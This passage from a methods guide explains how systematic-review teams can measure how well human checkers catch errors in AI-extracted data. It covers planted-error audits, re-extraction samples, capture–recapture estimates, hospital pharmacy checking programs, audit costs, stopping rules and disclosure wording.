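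Scores for one person need far more data than most teams can collect. Suppose checkers catch 60% of planted errors on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The same calculation as for the screeners gives these figures:

| Planted errors per checker | Reliability of individual scores | Reports needed, at two errors each |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.44 | 10 |
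| 56 | 0.7 | 28 |
| 96 | 0.8 | 48 |
| 216 | 0.9 | 108 |

In the invented audit of 2,000 values, each of the four checkers had about 19 planted errors. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take five audits of that size, and by then the model and the checkers' skills would probably have changed. If the checkers' true rates varied by only 5 points, the same reliability would take four times as many planted errors. A team of four also cannot show that the better scorers catch more real errors, since a correlation across four people means almost nothing. Buser and colleagues had more than 400 people and still got a wide interval.

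### Finding the cause of a low score

Suppose that Carla, one of the four checkers, caught 9 of her 19 planted errors (47%), while the other three caught 36 of 56 (64%). Before concluding that she is less careful, the auditor should look at which errors she received. In that audit, the checkers together caught 60% of omissions, 80% of numbers from the wrong place and 40% of wrong kinds of number. If Carla happened to get 3, 4 and 12 of these, an average checker would have caught

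3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.4 = 9.8

of her errors. Her 9 is almost exactly what anyone would have managed. The auditor can avoid the problem by giving every checker the same mix.

Other causes leave different patterns, and a small experiment can often separate them.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the results | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The form | Everyone misses errors in one column, such as a box labelled only "N" | Use a form with separate boxes for people assigned and people analysed on a random half of the reports |
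| The workload | Scores fall late in a session or on busy days | Assign long and short batches at random, with the reports in random order |
| The type of error | Everyone misses it, on every form and in every batch | Open the report at the right page and ask whether the value is correct |
| The checker | One person catches fewer than expected, with the same errors, form and workload as colleagues | Repeat the audit with new planted errors |

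To test why checkers accept a standard error as a standard deviation, auditors can show them the relevant footnote. If checkers still accept the error, they need to learn the difference between the two measures. If they now catch it, they probably weren't reaching the footnote in their normal work, and a link that opens the report at the footnote may help more than statistics training.

Measuring the effect of busy days requires an experiment, because difficult reviews may also arrive on those days. The airport screeners in Buser's study usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes at the X-ray machine. A review team could also try shorter sessions, but it would have to compare them with its usual sessions to know whether they helped.

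A repeat audit is essential before blaming a checker, because the lowest score in any group usually includes some bad luck. With a reliability of 0.44, a checker who scores 20 points below average should score only about 9 points below average next time, without working any differently. The lowest scorer will therefore often improve after a training course, even if the course had no effect.

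## Deciding whether a review team should run audits routinely

Current guidance requires a person to check what an AI model extracts, but it doesn't require teams to measure how well that check works. A team can measure this by planting errors, or by re-extracting a sample of reports and counting the real errors the check missed. A single round takes roughly the same number of hours with either method, so the choice depends mostly on how often the model is wrong and how long the review will run.

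### What the guidance asks for

*Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of Cochrane's methods group for rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to finish sooner. The group says review teams should not fully automate any step, must have a person verify every AI output, and must describe in their protocol how they will verify it. The group wants human oversight to remain the core principle "despite its own fallibility", but doesn't ask teams to measure that fallibility.

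Cochrane and three other organisations that produce reviews similarly say, in their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), that review authors remain accountable for everything in a review and have to show that an AI tool doesn't undermine the review's reliability. The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations that more than 30 authors have been revising since 2024.

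RAISE distinguishes verification, which means checking that the AI's outputs are correct, from validation, which means testing whether the tool performs well enough for the particular review. In their talk *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair list data extraction among the tasks that need validation. They gave the talk in April 2026 to a US project that is updating standards for systematic reviews, according to the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). Two months later, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, was less strict in *Right tool, right job*, accepting either verification or validation for any tool built on a language model.

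Flemyng also acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for what counts as good enough. Cochrane is therefore setting its own limits in CESAR, a study that will test AI tools in about 15 review updates. It will drop any extraction tool whose sensitivity (the share of the data it finds) falls below 92% or whose major errors exceed 3%. These limits apply to the tools, not to the people who check their output.

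Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that CESAR will compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated extraction. If the same tool extracts the same reports with and without a person checking, the difference in errors will show how many the person removed. Until those results are available, a team can comply with all of this guidance even if its checker approves every value without reading it.

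### Re-extracting a sample

Many teams already check a sample of their extracted data. In *A Methodological Review of Simulation Studies Published in Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety*, a second reviewer extracted data from 20% of the articles to check consistency. The *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* calls for a reviewer to inspect 20% of an AI tool's outputs. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* had two people assess 1,075 AI-extracted fields from 25 of its 220 reviews, and 92.8% of the fields were accurate.

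The last two exercises measure the AI, not the human check. To measure the check, the team also needs to keep the AI's original values. After the normal check, two people re-extract data from a random sample of reports without seeing the AI's or the checker's values. Each sampled item then has an original value, a checked value and a correct value.

Suppose the model made 15 real errors in a sample of 300 values (5%). If the checkers corrected 9, their detection rate is 60%, and the 6 errors they missed are 2% of the sample.

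| | 300 re-extracted values | 60 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors available to catch | 15 real | 60 planted |
| Caught | 9 | 36 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| 95% interval | 36% to 80% | 47% to 71% |
| Values still wrong | 2% (0.9% to 4.3%) | Only by assuming that real errors are as easy to catch |

Planting errors measures the detection rate more precisely than re-extraction does, but for less realistic errors. Re-extraction gives only a rough detection rate, but it also gives a useful estimate of the errors left in the table, which readers care about most. If the sampled values come from only a dozen reports, the intervals for both re-extraction estimates should be somewhat wider, because errors cluster within reports.

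This comparison changes with a better model. If the model gets 1% of values wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three errors, too few to judge how well the checkers catch them. The sample can still be used to estimate the table's accuracy: if none of the 300 values is wrong after checking, the rule of three puts the table's remaining error rate below about 1%, whether that is due to the checkers or the model.

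Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, suggest choosing samples by risk instead of rechecking everything, for instance by verifying the main outcomes of influential trials, though they present this as an untested proposal. A team that samples outcome values more heavily has to reweight the results before estimating an error rate for the whole table.

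### The hours involved

The table below assumes a review of 80 reports with 25 values each. The 36 minutes per report is the average human extraction time in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*. The other times are guesses that a team should replace with its own.

| Method | Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-extraction | Two people each extract 12 reports | 36 minutes per report | 14.4 |
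| | Settle disagreements | 30, at 5 minutes each | 2.5 |
| | Compare the three sets of values | Mostly by script | 1.0 |
| | **Total** | | **17.9** |
| Planting | Two people each confirm 60 correct values | 3 minutes per value | 6.0 |
| | Design and insert the errors | 5 minutes each | 5.0 |
| | Look up flags on unaltered values | 40, at 5 minutes each | 3.3 |
| | Score, restore and verify | 4 minutes each | 4.0 |
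| | Debrief four checkers | Half an hour for checker and auditor | 4.0 |
| | **Total** | | **22.3** |

A first planted audit would also need a day or so for the notice, the scoring rules and the scripts.

If the model gets 5% of values wrong, a team would have to re-extract 48 reports to find 60 real errors, which would take about 72 hours. At 1%, it would have to re-extract 240 reports, three times as many as the review contains. Planting errors takes nearly the same amount of work whatever the model's error rate, so as models improve, it becomes the only practical way to measure how well the checkers catch errors. But better models also leave fewer real errors to learn from, so it becomes harder to know what a realistic error looks like.

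### Estimating what two people both missed

Two people working separately can miss the same error, which leaves a wrong value in the sample that is treated as correct. Capture–recapture, the method behind the seeding estimate, uses the overlap between the errors each person found to estimate how many they both missed.

Suppose Dina and Erik each extract the 300 values independently. Wherever one of them differs from the AI and turns out to be right, that person has found an AI error. Dina finds 12, Erik finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, so together they have found 14. Erik found 8 of Dina's 12, or two-thirds. If he finds two-thirds of all errors, his 10 imply a total of 15:

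total errors = Dina's errors × Erik's errors / errors found by both = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

One error would therefore have escaped them both. With 7 shared errors instead of 8, the estimated total would be 17, so small samples give only a rough estimate.

*Technicians checking technicians* describes a larger example, a study from the mid-1990s in which technicians and pharmacists each checked 10,608 hospital syringes. The two groups found 69 of the same errors, the technicians missed 17 and the pharmacists missed 14. If each group's misses are the errors that only the other group found, the pharmacists found 86 errors and the technicians 83. The formula gives 86 × 83 / 69, or about 103 errors, about three of which neither group found. By this estimate, the technicians caught about 80% of the errors and the pharmacists about 83%. The article reports their accuracy as 99.83% and 99.86%, which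 sounds far better because nearly all the syringes were right to begin with.

The method assumes that one person is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 errors, 60 easy and 40 hard, and each person finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
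| Found by each person | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Found by both | 48.6 | 1.6 | 50.2 |
| Found by at least one | 59.4 | 14.4 | 73.8 |

The formula gives 62 × 62 / 50.2, or about 77 errors in total. The team would conclude that about three errors were still hidden, when the real number is 26. In the insomnia trial, if neither person reads the footnote about standard errors, both will copy 0.6 as the standard deviation, agree with the AI and miss the error.

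The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different kinds of error, as a statistician and a doctor might, because their lists then overlap less. Two reviewers with the same training seem more likely to miss the same errors than to look for different ones, so a team should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Asking a second AI model

A second model can produce an independent extraction in minutes, so a person only has to check the disagreements. Gartlehner and colleagues encourage this for rapid reviews where one person extracts the data.

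AI has done fairly well in published tests as a second extractor, and the models have improved since. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of the model's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were completely false. The model did worse when a paper didn't report the item, so a person would have to investigate some values that aren't in the paper. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* found precision and recall of 89% to 92% for ChatGPT and Elicit, with invented information in 4% of the data.

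Some review teams already replace one of the two human coders with an AI tool. For *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, pairs of people coded 67 studies, while one person and Elicit coded the other 63. When that person and Elicit disagreed, the same person decided which answer was right. This saves time, but it lets a reviewer who misread a table overrule a correct answer.

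Cross-checking two models finds errors but doesn't measure how well a person resolves them. The record looks the same whether the person settles disagreements well or badly, and an error that both models make never reaches anyone. A system's accuracy can depend heavily on that person's work. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, describes a system, presented in November 2026, that uses the model's confidence to decide which values a person needs to see. Of 272 test values, it accepted 116 automatically, sent 154 to a person and hid two for manual entry. The final accuracy was 98.2%, assuming that the person corrects every error.

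The reported effort figures imply that 27 of the 154 values sent for checking were wrong. If the checker caught only 60% of those, about 11 errors would remain, in addition to the five among the automatically accepted values. Accuracy would then be about 94%, below Nowak and colleagues' 95% target. They were testing the routing, so it was reasonable to assume a perfect checker, but a team that adopts such a system still needs to know how good its own checkers are.

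### Hospital pharmacies

Hospital pharmacies have routinely planted errors for decades. In some American hospitals, one technician fills trays or carts with patients' medicines and another checks them, which frees pharmacists for other work. The technician who checks usually has to pass a test first.

Oregon Administrative Rules' *Technician Checking Validation Program (TCVP)*, in the text current in May 2025, requires a trainee to check 1,500 doses over five sessions, and a pharmacist plants at least three errors in each session. The pharmacist then rechecks every dose, discusses any errors with the trainee, and uses a written record to confirm that all the planted errors have been removed before the medicines leave. A trainee who makes more than three errors fails.

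Qualified technicians face unannounced checks of at least 300 doses, again with at least three planted errors. The checks are monthly at first, quarterly for at least a year after three passes in a row, and six-monthly after four quarterly passes. A technician who makes more than one error must pass another check within 30 days before doing any more checking, or else retrain.

The required accuracy of 99.8% is less demanding than it looks, because a trainee can miss 3 of 15 planted errors, a detection rate of 80%, and still pass if there are no other errors. In a later check with three planted errors, a technician who catches only 60% of errors would pass about 65% of the time. The same technician would pass three monthly checks in a row only 27% of the time, so the checks detect poor performance mainly through repetition.

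Planting errors still makes for a much better test than measuring accuracy alone. Without planted errors, a technician checking prescriptions can score well simply because a colleague filled them all correctly. The Northland Association of Pharmacy Technicians' *Tech-Check-Tech Toolkit* (2021), a template for pharmacies in North Dakota, sets a standard of 99% accuracy over at least five audits of 20 or more prescriptions, with no planted errors. If colleagues fill 1% of prescriptions wrongly, a checker who approved 100 prescriptions without checking them would have about a 74% chance of meeting that standard.

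Published detection rates vary with the task. Pharmacy Times (2003) reports that independent double checks caught 93% to 97% of the artificial errors in simulated orders and medication carts. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* reports that staff in 57 pharmacies caught only 59% of the errors planted in prescriptions for invented patients. The Dutch staff had to judge whether a prescription was safe, while checking a cart mostly means matching a label to an order. They also knew that the patients were part of a test, so their everyday rate may be lower.

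Extraction involves both kinds of work. Checking copied digits is like the medicine cart task, while deciding whether 0.6 is a standard deviation or a standard error is like the prescription task. A review team therefore can't assume that the 93% to 97% range applies to its whole table.

Pharmacies have also automated some of the matching. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Technician product verification* (2025) requires barcode scanning and forbids technicians to override it. Extraction has no barcodes to scan, but a script can similarly catch a few kinds of error by testing whether the number analysed exceeds the number assigned. Spending 22 hours on improving such a script may be more useful than measuring how often people miss errors it could catch.

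### Arguments for and against routine planting

Planted errors give direct evidence of whether checkers catch mistakes in the AI's extractions, which edit rates and approval times can't show. Nobody has yet shown in a review team that the catch rate for planted errors predicts the catch rate for real ones, but a team can test this with an occasional re-extraction.

Planting errors regularly can also reveal a sudden problem with the checking. Suppose a team normally catches 80% of planted errors, plants 20 in each update and investigates whenever the checkers catch 12 or fewer. If the true catch rate falls to 50%, the team has an 87% chance of investigating at the first update. If the rate stays at 80%, it will investigate only about 3% of updates. But if the rate slips to 70%, the chance of investigating at the first update is less than a quarter, so small audits are much less useful for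 detecting a slow decline than a collapse.

A third use of audits is to compare forms or ways of working. The comparison is mostly fair as long as each form gets the same kinds of error, even if the planted errors are too easy. But the form that does best might help only with the kinds of error the auditor chose.

The time an audit takes is hard to justify for a small review. Based on the times in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT*, a person takes 13 minutes per report to check the AI's extraction, about 23 minutes less than human extraction takes. The six reviews in *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* saved a median of 41 minutes per report, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. For 80 reports, the total saving would be 31 to 55 hours, and a 22-hour audit would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of it. For 15 reports,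 the saving would be 6 to 10 hours, less than the audit takes. A long-running review can spread the work over time, since it can reuse its rules and scripts and plant fewer errors in each audit.

Planted errors are less likely to contaminate the review's data if checkers work on a separate copy, though no procedure removes the risk entirely. A team that can't maintain both a separate copy and a reliable list of planted errors should re-extract the data instead, because re-extraction doesn't require adding wrong values to the table.

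Distrust depends mostly on how managers use the results. Oregon's technicians can lose the right to check, which makes sense for a job that requires a qualification, but individual scores in a review team are too uncertain to support such decisions. If the manager can't promise to keep scores out of appraisals, it is fairer to re-extract the data and report only team totals.

Finally, people may learn what to expect from the test. Oregon's rule is public, so a technician who recognises a check knows that it contains at least three planted errors. A review team can keep the number secret, but it would still have to re-extract data to find out whether its checkers were getting better at catching planted errors but not real ones.

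### What different teams should do

A small one-off review should not plant errors. If it has 15 reports, the team's time is better spent having a second person extract all the outcome data without seeing the AI's values. Cochrane requires independent extraction of outcome data anyway, and every disagreement the team resolves improves the review itself. The team can use a second AI model for less important items, such as the country where a trial took place.

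Routine audits are easiest to justify for a large living review. The team should first re-extract about 12 reports, with the AI's original values saved, to learn which errors the model makes and how many the human checkers miss. It can then plant about 20 errors at each update, spread over at least ten new reports. If an update has fewer than ten, the team can combine several updates into one audit. It should re-extract another sample whenever the model or the prompt changes, because the planted errors may no longer resemble the ones the model makes.

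A software platform that serves many teams can run audits too large for any one of them. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 90% takes about 200 planted errors for each version of a form, or 400 in all, which could be split among forty teams with ten errors each. The platform can also build the export block into the software, much as airport X-ray systems insert and remove their own test images. Each team has to opt in, and the platform shouldn't rank teams whose reports differ in difficulty.

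Platforms also have a commercial interest in the results. According to Flemyng, there may be reason to reject a tool if claims about its performance rest only on the developers' own studies. An outside group should therefore choose the errors and analyse the responses, and the platform should agree in advance to publish whatever the group finds. Platforms that don't plant errors should still let teams download the AI's original values, because re-extraction can't measure how well the human check works without them.

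A funder who reads that humans verified all the data should ask what the checkers compared, whether they could see the AI's answer, and how many errors they missed. Most teams won't be able to answer the last question, but no guidance requires them to, so the funder shouldn't reject the work for that alone. The funder could instead pay for outsiders to re-extract 12 randomly chosen reports, which takes about 18 hours on the assumptions above. The funder shouldn't set a pass mark for catching planted errors, because a team can reach almost any mark by planting errors that are easier to catch.

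### When to stop

A team should write its stopping rules before the first audit, when it has no results to defend. These would suit most living reviews:

- Suspend planting at once if a planted value reaches an analysis or anyone outside the team, and don't resume until someone has found out how it got there.
- After three audits without a marked fall in detection, plant half as often. Return to the original schedule if the model, the form or most of the checkers change.
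- Stop planting if re-extraction shows that the table is already good enough, for example because none of 300 checked values is wrong.
- Stop planting if checkers keep catching far more planted errors than real ones after two attempts to make the planted ones more realistic.
- Stop if two audits in a row lead to no change in how the team works and no result could plausibly lead to one.

The team also needs a rule for when to abandon the check. It could decide that if more than 3% of a sample's values still contain major errors after checking, two people will extract that type of data independently from then on. The 3% comes from CESAR's limit for AI tools, and a review that informs decisions about dangerous drugs may need a stricter limit.

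### What to publish

Published reviews give little detail about how people check AI output. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 reviews with a statement about AI use. Only two included the prompts, and the descriptions of human validation were inadequate. Because 92% of the reviews used AI tools only for writing, the sample shows little about extraction.

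Cochrane's template for disclosing AI use has a place for the degree of human oversight, where a team can put its results. For the examples above, the statement might read:

> A language model extracted 2,000 values from 80 reports; the supplement gives its version, the dates and our prompts. One reviewer compared each value with the report while seeing the model's answer. Two other people then re-extracted 300 values from 12 randomly chosen reports without seeing any earlier answers. The model got 15 of these 300 values wrong. The reviewers had corrected 9 of the errors, and we corrected the 6 that remained (2.0% of the 300 values, 95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%). In a separate working copy, we altered 60 correct values to imitate the model's known errors. Reviewers knew that some values might be altered but not which ones. They flagged 36 of the 60 altered values (60%, 95% interval 47% to 71%)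 and 37 of about 1,840 correct values (2.0%). No altered value entered the analysis. The supplement lists every planted error by type and gives our scoring rules.

The intervals in this example ignore clustering, and a team reporting real results should either say so or adjust for it. A team that did not measure missed errors can be just as clear in one sentence: "One reviewer compared every value with the report, but we did not measure how many errors this missed."
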